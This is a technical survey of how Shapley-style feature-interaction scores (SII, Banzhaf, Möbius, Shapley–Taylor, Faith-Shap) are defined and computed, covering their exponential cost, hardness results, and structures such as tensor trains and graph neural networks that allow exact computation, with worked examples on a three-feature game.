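# Computing Higher-Order Feature Interactions: Exponential Cost and Scalable Estimators

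## What an interaction score measures and why computing it is expensive

A feature interaction explanation lists which groups of inputs jointly changed one output of a machine-learning model, and by how much beyond their separate effects. The inputs may be words, image patches or table columns. More common explanations give each input its own number. SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, calculates these numbers using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Interaction explanations extend this idea to groups of inputs. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the usual definitions average over every possible subset of the inputs.

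*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses "Her acting never fails to impress" as its running example of what single-word scores get wrong. The sentence is a compliment, although "never" and "fails" are both negative words. Given a sentiment classifier, single-word methods attribute positive sentiment to each of them, because removing "never" turns the sentence into a complaint and removing "fails" leaves something that is hardly praise. Both scores correctly measure the effect of removing one word, but anyone who relied on them would expect "Her acting fails to impress" to be classified as positive. The positive sentiment comes from the two words together, which a list of single-word scores cannot represent.

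The problem also arises outside language. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) explains a predicted house price from a California dataset. When the features are scored individually, longitude and latitude both raise the predicted price. When the pair is also scored, the positive effect of latitude disappears, leaving the effect of the two coordinates together, which point to San Francisco.

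### Masks and the value function

A feature is a unit of input that can be kept or removed, and n is the number of features. The analyst chooses the unit. The sentence about the acting has six features if each word is a feature. A bundle of encyclopaedia articles might have a hundred features if each sentence is one, and thousands if each word is. A mask specifies which of the n features to keep and which to remove, so there are 2^n masks.

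Most models cannot take an input with missing features, so each removed feature needs a replacement. For text, Kang and colleagues replaced each removed word with a placeholder token. For a photograph, they divided the picture into a 6 by 8 grid and blurred the removed cells. For tables, a common method is to average the model's output over other values that the removed column takes in the data.

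The value function ν(T) gives the model's output as a number when only the features in the subset T are present. For a sentiment classifier, ν(T) can be the logit of the positive class, which is the raw score before the model converts it to a probability. A model that writes text does not output a single number like this, so *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures how probable the model's answer to the full prompt is when the model is given the masked prompt instead.

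Every score below depends only on the value function ν, so no estimator can correct for a poor choice of placeholder. If one analyst blurs the image patches and another paints them grey, they have different value functions and will get different interaction scores, even if both compute them exactly.

### From single features to groups

The marginal contribution of feature i, ν(T ∪ {i}) − ν(T), is how much the output changes when i joins the features already in T. It depends heavily on T. For example, "never" contributes a great deal when T contains "fails" and something quite different when it does not. The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of its marginal contributions over all subsets T that lack i. If T has t features, its weight is t!(n − t − 1)!/n!. This is equivalent to choosing a size for T at random, with every size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, and then choosing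 at random among the subsets of that size. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, it is the only rule that satisfies his three axioms, which include symmetry between interchangeable players and linearity in ν.

For a pair, the corresponding building block is the discrete derivative. Add both features to T, note the change in output, and subtract the change that each would have caused alone:

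Δ_ij(T) = ν(T ∪ {i, j}) − ν(T ∪ {i}) − ν(T ∪ {j}) + ν(T)

For a larger group S, the same subtraction extends to a sum of ν(T ∪ L) over every subset L of S, with a plus sign when |S| − |L| is even and a minus sign when it is odd. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python package for computing such scores, and interprets a positive value as synergy, a negative one as redundancy, and zero as features whose effects simply add. Suppose a review contains two words of praise, either of which is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. With nothing else present, the discrete derivative for the pair is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which is negative because the second word adds nothing once the first is present.

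An interaction index averages the numbers for all contexts T into a single score, since one number per context is too many. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens characterised the two classic indices in 1999, and *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) describes both. The Shapley interaction index (SII) gives every context size the same total weight, and for a single feature it equals the Shapley value. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight whatever its size, so most of the total weight falls on contexts containing about half of the remaining features, because most subsets are roughly that size.

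The Möbius coefficient is the extreme case. It puts all the weight on the empty context, so it is simply the discrete derivative of the group with everything else removed. It also has a second meaning that makes it useful throughout this subject. Any value function is a sum of AND terms, one per group, where a term switches on only if the whole group is present, and the Möbius coefficient is the size of that term. (Expanding ν in parity terms instead gives the Fourier coefficients.)

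The table gives the weights that *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) lists for a group S with s members. For a group U that contains S and has u members, the right-hand column shows how much of U's AND term is included in the score of S.

| Score of S | Weight on a context with t features | Share of the AND term of U |
|---|---|---|
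| Shapley interaction index | t!(n − s − t)!/(n − s + 1)! | 1/(u − s + 1) |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/2^(n − s) | 1/2^(u − s) |
| Möbius coefficient | 1 if t = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if U = S, otherwise 0 |

The AND term of U adds to the discrete derivative of S only in contexts that contain the other u − s members of U, so its share is the probability that a context contains all of them. Under Banzhaf weights, each member is present independently with probability 1/2, which gives 1/2^(u − s). The SII weights correspond to putting all the features in random order, with S as a single block, and taking the features ahead of the block as the context. The block must then come last among u − s + 1 items, itself and the other members of U, which has probability 1/(u − s + 1).

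The choice of weights can change an interaction score from positive to zero or negative. Tsai and colleagues describe a job for eleven people that needs at least two of them. Each person on the team contributes 1, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because of friction. For any two of the eleven, the discrete derivative is 1.9 if nobody else is there, because together they make the job possible. It is −1.1 with one colleague already present and −0.1 with two or more. The pair's Möbius coefficient is the derivative with nobody else present, 1.9. The SII averages over ten context sizes, from zero colleagues to nine, and comes to (1.9 − 1.1 − 8 × 0.1)/10 = 0. The Banzhaf index averages over 512 contexts, only one of which is empty, and comes to about −0.11.

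Tsai and colleagues criticize the SII for this, since the two people get in each other's way in nearly every team. The score is exactly zero only by coincidence, though, and the real disagreement is over whether the empty room should get a tenth of the weight. For a language model, the empty room is a prompt in which every other word is a placeholder, and it is not obvious that the model's behaviour on such a prompt should count for much.

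### A three-feature game worked by hand

Game theorists call a value function a game, and a game with three features is small enough to compute in full. Suppose the AND terms are 1 for {1,2}, 0.5 for {3}, 0.6 for {1,2,3} and zero for every other group. Then ν for any subset is the sum of the terms of the groups it contains.

| Features present | Active AND terms | ν |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
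| {1} | none | 0 |
| {2} | none | 0 |
| {3} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {2,3} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 + 0.5 + 0.6 | 2.1 |

Feature 1 has a marginal contribution of 0 to the empty set, 1 to {2}, 0 to {3} and 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6 to {2,3}. The Shapley weights for these four sets are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so its Shapley value is 1/6 + 1.6/3 = 0.7. Feature 2 is symmetric with feature 1, so its value is also 0.7. Feature 3 contributes 0.5 to each of the empty set, {1} and {2}, and 1.1 to {1,2}, so its value is 0.5 × 2/3 + 1.1/3 = 0.7.

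There is a quicker way to get the same numbers. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) writes a feature's Shapley value as the sum of all the AND terms that contain it, each divided by the number of features in the term. Feature 1 receives half of 1 and a third of 0.6, and feature 3 receives all of 0.5 and a third of 0.6, so both come to 0.7.

The three features have identical scores but affect the output differently. Feature 3 changes the output on its own, while features 1 and 2 have an effect only when both are present. A model that just added 0.7 for each feature present would have the same three Shapley values, so those values alone cannot distinguish the two models.

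The pairwise scores distinguish them. Each pair among three features has two contexts, with the third feature absent or present, and the SII weights each by one half. The discrete derivative of {1,2} is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when feature 3 is absent and 2.1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.6 when it is present, so the SII is 1.3. For {1,3}, the derivative is 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 when feature 2 is absent and 2.1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.6 when it is present, so the SII is 0.3, and {2,3} has the same score by symmetry. In the purely additive model, all three scores would be zero.

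| Group | Möbius coefficient | SII | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| {2} | 0 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| {3} | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The pair {1,3} has a score of 0.3 even though the model contains no term for that pair. The score is half of the three-way term, 0.6. That term also contributes to the scores of the other two pairs and all three single features, and it is counted in full in the score of the triple. This double counting is why the SII column sums to 4.6 when the output to be explained is only 2.1. Other indices avoid it, and their scores add up to the prediction.

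*KernelSHAP-IQ*, by Fumagalli and colleagues, gives a recursion that can be used to check the arithmetic. The SII of a pair equals the Shapley value of the two features merged into one, minus the Shapley value of each in a game without the other. Features 1 and 2 merged contribute 1 without feature 3 and 1.6 with it, so their Shapley value is the average, 1.3. Feature 1 contributes nothing in the game without feature 2, and feature 2 contributes nothing in the game without feature 1, so both of those Shapley values are 0. The SII is therefore 1.3 − 0 − 0 = 1.3.

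### The number of model calls

The pair {1,2} needed all eight values of ν, and in general a pair needs all 2^n. It has 2^(n − 2) contexts, and the discrete derivative in each context uses four outputs that no other context uses. A group of any size s also needs all 2^n outputs, because it has 2^(n − s) contexts with 2^s outputs each. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the whole family of indices as one sum over all subsets, in which the outputs are the same for every group and only their weights change.

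Computing one exact SII score takes 2^n model calls, and computing all of them takes no more, because the rest is arithmetic on the stored outputs. For a black box, every call is necessary. Each mask has a non-zero weight, and an untried mask could produce any output, so leaving out even one leaves the score undetermined. This argument does not apply to models whose structure is known, such as decision trees. The Möbius coefficient is the exception among the scores, because for a group of s features it needs only the 2^s subsets of the group, or four calls for a pair. However, it measures the pair only in an otherwise empty input, where the eleven-person job gave 1.9.

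With 20 features, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, masks to evaluate, each requiring a model call. If each call takes a tenth of a second, a single explanation takes 29 hours, and with 30 features it takes more than three years. A paragraph of a hundred words, with each word treated as a feature, has about 1.27 × 10^30 masks. Thies and colleagues used exhaustive evaluation only up to 25 features, which requires about 33.6 million masks. Muschalik and colleagues stored every output for their test games of up to 16 features so that other researchers would not have to repeat up to 65,536 calls in each experiment.

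The weights leave some room for approximation. For a pair among 20 features, the Banzhaf index gives each context a weight of 1/262,144, so no single mask matters much and a random sample of masks can stand in for the rest. Estimators differ in how large a sample they need.

### The number of scores

The other difficulty is the number of quantities to estimate, store and read, which does not depend on how long the model takes to run.

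| n | Masks (2^n) | Pairs | Triples | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | 120 | 252 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10^30 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75,287,520 |
| 1,000 | 1.07 × 10^301 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 8.25 × 10^12 |

Papers usually write this count as O(n^k) for groups of up to k features, which gives the correct growth rate but can mislead about the size. Butler and colleagues compare a budget of 20,000 model calls with "all possible 100^5 interactions", or ten billion. Because the order of the members doesn't matter, 100 features form about 75 million distinct groups of five, which is still a large number. Reporting scores for groups of every size would not help either. According to *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016), the SII is an invertible transform of the value function, so the full set of 2^n scores only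 restates the original 2^n outputs.

The number of interaction scores and the number of model calls both grow rapidly with n, but they have to be reduced in different ways. Reporting only pairs cuts the number of scores for 100 features to 4,950, but computing those scores exactly still takes just as many model calls. Sampling masks reduces the number of calls without changing the number of scores.

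For a large model, the calls usually account for most of the computation. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). With 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 2,000 tokens, one call takes about 32 trillion operations, while using its result to update 4,950 pair scores takes a few thousand. In their runtime tests for *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues also found that evaluating the model took most of the time and that their method added little. However, their test input had only 16 words, and so only 696 groups of up to three. Butler and colleagues consider even 20,000 calls computationally impractical for large models, and that figure is for a method that already exploits a good deal of structure.

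Computing the scores takes a larger share of the runtime when the model is small or the groups are large. Kang and colleagues timed several methods on film reviews of increasing length, using DistilBERT, a compact language model, and a fixed number of masks. The runtime of the methods that enumerate every group rose sharply as the reviews grew longer. This increase came mainly from computing the scores, since slower model calls on longer text could not account for most of it when the number of masks stayed the same. Storage is also a limit. At eight bytes each, the scores for all groups of five take about 600 megabytes for 100 features and 66 terabytes for 1,000.

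A less visible limit is statistical. Ordinary regression treats each score as an unknown, and it has no unique solution when the unknowns outnumber the observations. Butler and colleagues allowed at most 8n·log₂(n) masks per input, or 36,864 observations for a review of 512 words. Such a review contains more than 22 million triples, or about 600 unknown scores per observation. Even with 100 features, fitting all groups of up to three takes at least 166,751 model calls, one for each score and one for the constant term, unless the analyst assumes that most scores are zero.

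## When exact computation is provably hard and which model structures avoid it

Computing an exact SII score for a black-box model takes all 2^n model calls, because the score depends on every output and the output for an untried mask could be anything. This is true no matter how a method chooses its masks or how much it computes between calls.

This bound applies only to exact scores, and the error from skipping a mask can be tiny. For a pair among 20 features, an output has a weight of 1/19 in the empty context but only about 1/924,000 in a context of nine features. The bound also holds only if nothing is known about the untried outputs. Restricting them, for example by assuming that only a few interactions are non-zero, can greatly reduce the number of calls.

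### When the model's formula is known

The query bound does not apply if the analyst can read the model's formula. For example, an analyst can tell from the formula of a linear regression that every interaction is zero, without running the model. When the formula is available, the difficulty depends on how many computing steps it takes to get the scores from it.

Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, pointed out that the complexity of solving a game means little if the game is given as a table of 2^n coalition values, because reading the table already takes exponential time. They instead studied a game described by a graph with weighted edges, in which a coalition earns the total weight of the edges between its members, like cities sharing the income from the highways that connect them. A player's Shapley value is half the total weight of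 its edges, and computing all the values takes about n² operations. With 100 players, 4,950 edge weights replace 1.27 × 10^30 coalition values. Interactions are even easier to compute, because the SII of a pair is the weight of its edge. This holds because the edge weights are the Möbius coefficients of the pairs, and the coefficients of all larger coalitions are zero.

A game can have a short description and still have Shapley values that are hard to compute. In a weighted voting game, a coalition wins if its members' votes reach a quota, so n + 1 numbers describe a game with n players. Computing its Shapley values exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as deciding whether such a formula has any solution.) Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard or NP-hard problem,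 and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The voting game is also about the simplest possible neural network, a single unit that switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold.

Both labels describe the worst case within a class of models as n grows, but a small problem can still be tractable. With 15 features, 32,768 calls give exact scores for any network.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) defines ν(T) as the model's average output when the features in T are fixed and the others vary at random. It shows that, if the features are independent, computing the Shapley values is as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as computing the model's average output. The Shapley values are therefore easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression and networks with sigmoid units.

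The hardness result for logistic regression applies to the predicted probability but not to the log-odds. The log-odds are a linear function of the inputs, so all their interactions are zero and every score takes almost no computation.

The difficulty of exact computation also depends on how removed features are replaced. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three options: a fixed value, random values drawn without regard to the kept features, and random values conditional on them. For decision trees and linear regression, the first two options allow polynomial-time algorithms, but conditioning on the kept features makes the problem NP-hard when the values come from a dataset. Under the first two options, the problem is also easy for tree ensembles that add up the outputs of their trees, because the Shapley value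 of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values. It is hard for ensembles whose trees vote on a class, because a majority vote is not a sum. For neural networks, the problem is hard even with a fixed replacement value, the simplest option and the usual one for text.

### From interaction scores to expected values

These results apply to single features. Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, extended Van den Broeck's criterion to groups of features. Their theorem covers every interaction index whose weights depend only on the sizes of the group and the context, including the SII and the Banzhaf index. It reduces computing a score to computing a modest number of expected values of the model under product distributions, in which the features vary independently.

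The reduction works because such an index depends on the outputs only through certain totals. For a pair, these are the sums of ν over all contexts of each size, with neither, one or both members of the pair added, which makes 3(n − 1) totals. To recover them, the reduction keeps each of the other features at random with probability z/(1 + z). The expected output, multiplied by a suitable power of 1 + z, is a polynomial in z whose coefficients are the totals. Computing the expectation at enough values of z gives a system of linear equations that determines them. A second variable, used in the same way for the members of the pair, separates the totals by how many members are added.

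For example, in the three-feature game from the previous section, the discrete derivative of the pair {1,2} was 1 without feature 3 and 1.6 with it. At z = 1, feature 3 is present half the time, so the expected derivative is 1.3, and multiplying it by 1 + z = 2 gives 2.6. At z = 3, feature 3 is present three quarters of the time, so the expected derivative is 1.45, and multiplying it by 1 + z = 4 gives 5.8. The line through these two points is 1 + 1.6z. Its coefficients are the two derivatives, and their average is the SII, 1.3.

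In general, a group of m features needs (n − m + 1)(m + 1) expected values. The Banzhaf index needs only 2^m, regardless of how many features the input has, because its weights are equivalent to keeping each feature with probability 1/2, which leaves no polynomial to recover. The counts for 100 features are as follows.

| Group size m | Expected values for the SII | Expected values for the Banzhaf index |
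|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 |
| 2 | 297 | 4 |
| 3 | 392 | 8 |
| 5 | 576 | 32 |

Explaining a pair among 100 words can take far more than 297 model calls, because each expected value is itself an average over an exponential number of inputs. Whether there is a faster way to compute that average depends on the model. For linear regression, it is the model's output when every feature is set to its mean. For a decision tree, it is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching that leaf. Estimating the expected values by sampling works poorly, because solving the equations magnifies small errors, and the magnification increases rapidly with n.

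If Shapley values are easy to compute for a class of models under independent features, so are the pairwise and three-way SII scores, which means the hardness does not come from the order of the interaction.

Barceló and colleagues also proved a converse, that a fast algorithm for the scores gives a fast algorithm for the expected values, provided that the index puts some weight on the empty context when it scores a single feature. The Shapley value meets this condition, and the proof for it takes one line because the values add up to the model's output minus its expected output. The Banzhaf index also meets it, but the proof is harder. Without this condition, the converse can fail. For example, an index that measures only the effect of removing one feature from the full input can be computed quickly for any model, even one whose expected output is intractable. The proof uses single-feature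 scores, so it applies only to an index that includes these as well as group scores.

### Tensor networks

A value function on n features is a table of 2^n numbers, or equivalently an n-dimensional array, called a tensor. A tensor network stores this array as several smaller ones and recovers any entry by multiplying and summing their entries. In a tensor train, the smaller arrays form a chain, with one array per feature. Each array holds one matrix for when the feature is present and one for when it is absent, and the output for a mask is the product of the n matrices that the mask selects. The size of these matrices is the rank, χ. With 50 features and a rank of 16, about 25,600 numbers represent 1.1 × 10^15 outputs.

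The output of such a network is multilinear, that is, linear in each feature's slot when the other slots stay fixed. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* uses this property in a method called TN-SHAP. A feature with value x enters as the vector (x, 1) when present and (0, 1) when absent. The discrete derivative of a pair combines four outputs, but because of linearity the subtraction can take place inside the slots, before the network runs:

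g(present, present) − g(present, absent) − g(absent, present) + g(absent, absent) = g(difference, difference)

The "difference" is the present vector minus the absent one, (x, 0). For a group of k features, one evaluation replaces 2^k evaluations. In the three-feature game, the value function is p₁p₂ + 0.5p₃ + 0.6p₁p₂p₃, where each p is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Putting difference vectors in slots 1 and 2 removes every term that doesn't contain both p₁ and p₂, which leaves 1 + 0.6p₃. This equals 1 without feature 3 and 1.6 with it, as before.

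TN-SHAP handles the remaining features by the same interpolation as above, with n − k + 1 evaluations. A group of five among 50 features takes 46 evaluations, compared with 1,472 if each discrete derivative needed all 32 terms. Each group takes O(n·poly(χ) + n²) time, which is polynomial in both the number of features and the rank.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves that computing Shapley values is #P-hard for tensor networks with arbitrary connections, because any logical formula can be converted into such a network. Shapley values for tensor trains take polynomial time to compute, and with enough parallel processors the time grows only as (log n)². Decision trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks can all be converted into tensor trains.

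The same paper shows that a binarized neural network, in which every weight and activation is +1 or −1, also converts into a tensor train, in time proportional to R^W times a polynomial. W is the width of the network and R is the number of active inputs needed to switch a unit on. With R = 5, the factor R^W is about 10 million for a width of 10 and 8 × 10^69 for a width of 100. Depth affects only the polynomial, but making a network shallow does not help, because the problem is already hard with one hidden layer.

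*Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) extends the result to groups of features using the Shapley–Taylor index, a relative of the SII whose scores add up to the prediction. A discrete derivative with respect to one feature changes only that feature's link in the chain, so a derivative for k features changes k links and leaves the structure intact. For any fixed order, each score can be computed with the same fast parallel algorithm as the Shapley value, while for general tensor networks the problem is again #P-hard. Hasegawa and Okada note that writing down all the scores up to order k takes about n^k steps with any method, and that the rank needed to represent a given value function may grow exponentially with n.

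### Approximating a black box by a tensor network

For a black box, the analyst must first fit a tensor network to the model's outputs, and the scores are exact only for the fitted network. If the network and the model differ by at most ε on every mask, a score for k features is off by at most 2^k·ε, or 4ε for a pair and 32ε for a group of five. This bound is hard to use in practice because finding ε would take all 2^n model calls, and a good average fit on a sample of masks does not rule out a large error on some other mask.

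In the experiments in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, accuracy fell quickly as interaction order increased. On a diabetes dataset with ten features and a small neural network as the black box, the cosine similarity between the estimated and exact scores (1 is perfect) was 0.99 for single features, 0.64 for pairs and 0.14 for triples. However, after fitting, TN-SHAP computed the scores in a few milliseconds, and one fitted network worked for a neighbourhood of similar inputs.

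The comparison with other methods in these experiments is hard to interpret. KernelSHAP-IQ, which estimates interactions by regression, reached only 0.68 for pairs with a budget of 10,000 calls. Ten features have only 1,024 masks, so it should have been essentially exact at that budget. Most likely, the reference scores and the KernelSHAP-IQ scores came from different value functions. If so, the benchmark is weak evidence about which method is more accurate. The tests with 50 and 100 inputs used synthetic functions that depend on a tenth of the inputs, and measured whether TN-SHAP found those inputs, but not whether it estimated their interactions accurately.

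### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network makes predictions about graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each layer updates every node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. After ℓ layers, a node's vector can depend only on nodes within ℓ steps. The network then pools the node vectors, usually by summing or averaging them, and an output layer turns the result into a prediction.

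*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an exact algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ. If the pooling and output layer are both linear, the prediction is a sum of terms, one per node, each depending only on that node's ℓ-step neighbourhood. A group of atoms that does not fit inside any single neighbourhood therefore has a Möbius coefficient of zero. A group's coefficient depends only on the outputs for its subsets, so the remaining coefficients require only the masks whose kept atoms lie within one neighbourhood. All the SII and Banzhaf scores can then be calculated from these coefficients.

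In a chain of 30 atoms, each neighbourhood in a two-layer network contains at most five consecutive atoms. Only 432 subsets of the chain fit inside a neighbourhood, so exact computation takes 432 model calls instead of 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. Real molecules branch and form rings, which makes the neighbourhoods larger. Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 calls for one molecule with 30 atoms. For some graphs with more than 100 nodes, fewer than 100,000 calls were enough when the network had one or two layers.

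The number of calls is at most n times 2 to the power of the largest neighbourhood's size, so it grows linearly with graph size but exponentially with neighbourhood size. Each extra layer enlarges the neighbourhoods. On a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the saving over exhaustive evaluation was roughly 100,000-fold with one layer, 10,000-fold with two and 100-fold with three. In a densely connected graph, a neighbourhood can cover nearly the whole graph after only a few layers.

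The method requires a linear output because a non-linear function of a sum mixes its terms. Squaring a + b, for example, produces the term 2ab. In a molecule, this mixing creates interactions between atoms at opposite ends. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced the linear output layer with a small two-layer network, these interactions appeared, although both models were about equally accurate. For the same reason, in classification the method explains the logits rather than the probabilities. Many graph networks already have linear outputs.

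### Transformers

None of these exact shortcuts applies to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Attention lets a token use information from all earlier tokens in a single layer, and in some models from later tokens too. The last token's neighbourhood is the whole prompt after one layer, so restricting the masks to one neighbourhood saves no computation. The tensor-network papers do not convert a transformer into a tensor train of manageable rank. The result on binarized networks is not encouraging either, because language models have layers thousands of units wide.

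The hardness proofs do not formally cover transformers either. The classification by Marzouk and colleagues includes feed-forward and recurrent networks. Transformers contain feed-forward layers, so their worst case is unlikely to be easier. A particular trained model may still be easier than the worst case.

The reduction by Barceló and colleagues holds for any model, including transformers. It turns the SII of a pair among 100 words into 297 averages over random masks, but no known method computes even one of those averages exactly for a transformer without running it on exponentially many masks. Fitting a tensor network to the transformer is possible in principle, but the published tests of TN-SHAP used small networks and synthetic functions. In practice, analysts treat a language model as a black box, so the query bound applies in full unless they assume something about the model's interactions.

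## Limiting the interaction order and grouping the inputs

The oldest assumption about a model's interactions is that only small groups of features interact. If no group larger than k has an effect of its own, the value function is a sum of AND terms with at most k members each, and every larger group has a Möbius coefficient of zero. Michel Grabisch introduced these games in 1997 and called them k-additive. For example, a linear regression is 1-additive, and Deng and Papadimitriou's highway game, which has a weight for each pair of cities, is 2-additive.

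Exact computation is feasible in a k-additive game when k is small. A group's Möbius coefficient depends only on the masks within that group, so the masks that keep at most k features determine all the coefficients, from which every other score can be calculated. With 100 features, there are 5,051 such masks for k = 2, 166,751 for k = 3 and about 79 million for k = 5.

If the assumption is wrong, the results can be far off. Tsai and colleagues count their job for eleven people as a game of order two, but because the job needs at least two people, groups of every larger size also have nonzero coefficients. Three people produce 2.7 (1 each, minus 0.1 for each pair), while the AND terms of their three pairs add up to 5.7, so the trio has a coefficient of −3. An analyst who assumed k = 2 and ran the 67 masks with at most two people present would predict an output of 104.5 for the full team (55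 pairs at 1.9 each), when the true output is 5.5.

The answer also depends on which masks the analyst runs. The 67 masks with at most two people missing give a different 2-additive game, with coefficients of 1 for each person and −0.1 for each pair. Its predictions are correct for every team except a team of one. If a game really is 2-additive, both sets of masks give the same coefficients, so comparing them is a test that takes little computation. A mismatch shows that the game is not 2-additive, but a match does not prove that it is.

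### Making the scores add up to the prediction

Analysts often limit the order only to keep the explanation readable, without assuming that the larger terms are zero. They report scores for groups of up to k features, and these scores must also account for the effects of larger groups. The Shapley interaction index (SII) counts those effects several times, so its scores do not add up to the prediction.

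Three indices avoid this by making the scores up to order k sum to the output for the full input minus the output for the empty one, a property called efficiency. They differ in how they distribute the terms with more than k features, such as the AND term of 0.6 for {1,2,3} in the three-feature game when k = 2.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) introduced the simplest rule. Groups with fewer than k members keep their Möbius coefficients. Groups with exactly k members add to their own coefficients an equal share of the coefficient of each larger group that contains them. The name comes from the Taylor expansion in calculus, where a remainder term accounts for whatever the earlier terms leave out. According to the formula that Tsai and colleagues give, the score of a group of k features is a weighted average of its discrete derivatives, with weight k·t!(n − t − 1)!/n! on each context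 of t features. For a pair among three features, the weights are 2/3 on the empty context and 1/3 on the context containing the third feature. The pair {1,2} therefore scores 1 × 2/3 + 1.6 × 1/3 = 1.2, which is its own AND term plus a third of the triple's 0.6.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, start from the Shapley values and add one order at a time. They call the results n-Shapley values, but other authors write k-Shapley values, since n usually stands for the number of features. Groups of k features receive their SII, and every smaller group S receives a correction for double counting:

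Φ_k(S) = Φ_(k−1)(S) + B_(k−|S|) × (sum of the SII over all groups of k features that contain S)

The B's are the Bernoulli numbers (B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0, and so on). They are the only coefficients that make the scores add up correctly at every order. At order 2, the rule subtracts half of each pair's SII from both of its members. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.7 and belongs to pairs with an SII of 1.3 and 0.3, so its new score is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. Feature 3's new score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At order 3, further corrections turn all of this game's scores back into its Möbius coefficients.

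Tsai and colleagues' own index, Faith-Shap, predicts the model's output on each mask by adding up the scores of all the groups whose members are all present. It chooses the scores that minimize the weighted squared error of these predictions over all masks, while matching the output exactly on the empty and full ones. A mask with t features has a weight proportional to (n − 1)/(C(n,t)·t·(n − t)), where C(n,t) is the number of masks of that size, so nearly empty and nearly full masks count most. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index defined by this kind of least-squares fit that satisfies both efficiency and the group versions of Shapley's other axioms. The definition also suggests estimating the scores by regression on a sample of masks.

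The table gives the scores for the three-feature game at order 2.

| Group | Möbius coefficient | Shapley–Taylor | k-Shapley values | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| {3} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 0.2 of the triple's 0.6. The other two indices give each pair 0.3, for a total of 0.9, and then subtract 0.1 from each feature, which brings the total back to 0.6.

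The subtraction gives features 1 and 2 negative scores, even though adding either of them never lowers the output, but it makes the explanation's predictions for the other masks more accurate. With k-Shapley values or Faith-Shap, the predicted output is off by 0.1 on every mask with one or two features. Shapley–Taylor is exact for single features but overestimates the output for every pair by 0.2, and its total squared error is twice as large, 0.12 compared with 0.06.

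The k-Shapley values and Faith-Shap agree here only because the largest term has three members. The next table shows how each index distributes an AND term with coefficient 1 at order 2 as its number of members grows.

| Members of the AND term | Shapley–Taylor, each pair | k-Shapley values, each pair and each feature | Faith-Shap, each pair and each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.5 and −0.167 | 0.5 and −0.167 |
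| 4 | 0.167 | 0.333 and −0.25 | 0.3 and −0.2 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.111 and −0.4 | 0.055 and −0.145 |

A single ten-way term contains 45 pairs. k-Shapley values assign these pairs a total of 5 and the ten features a total of −4, which nearly cancel. A reader would see ten harmful features and 45 helpful interactions, although the model contains no effect of either kind. Faith-Shap's totals are smaller, about 2.5 and −1.5, but misleading in the same way.

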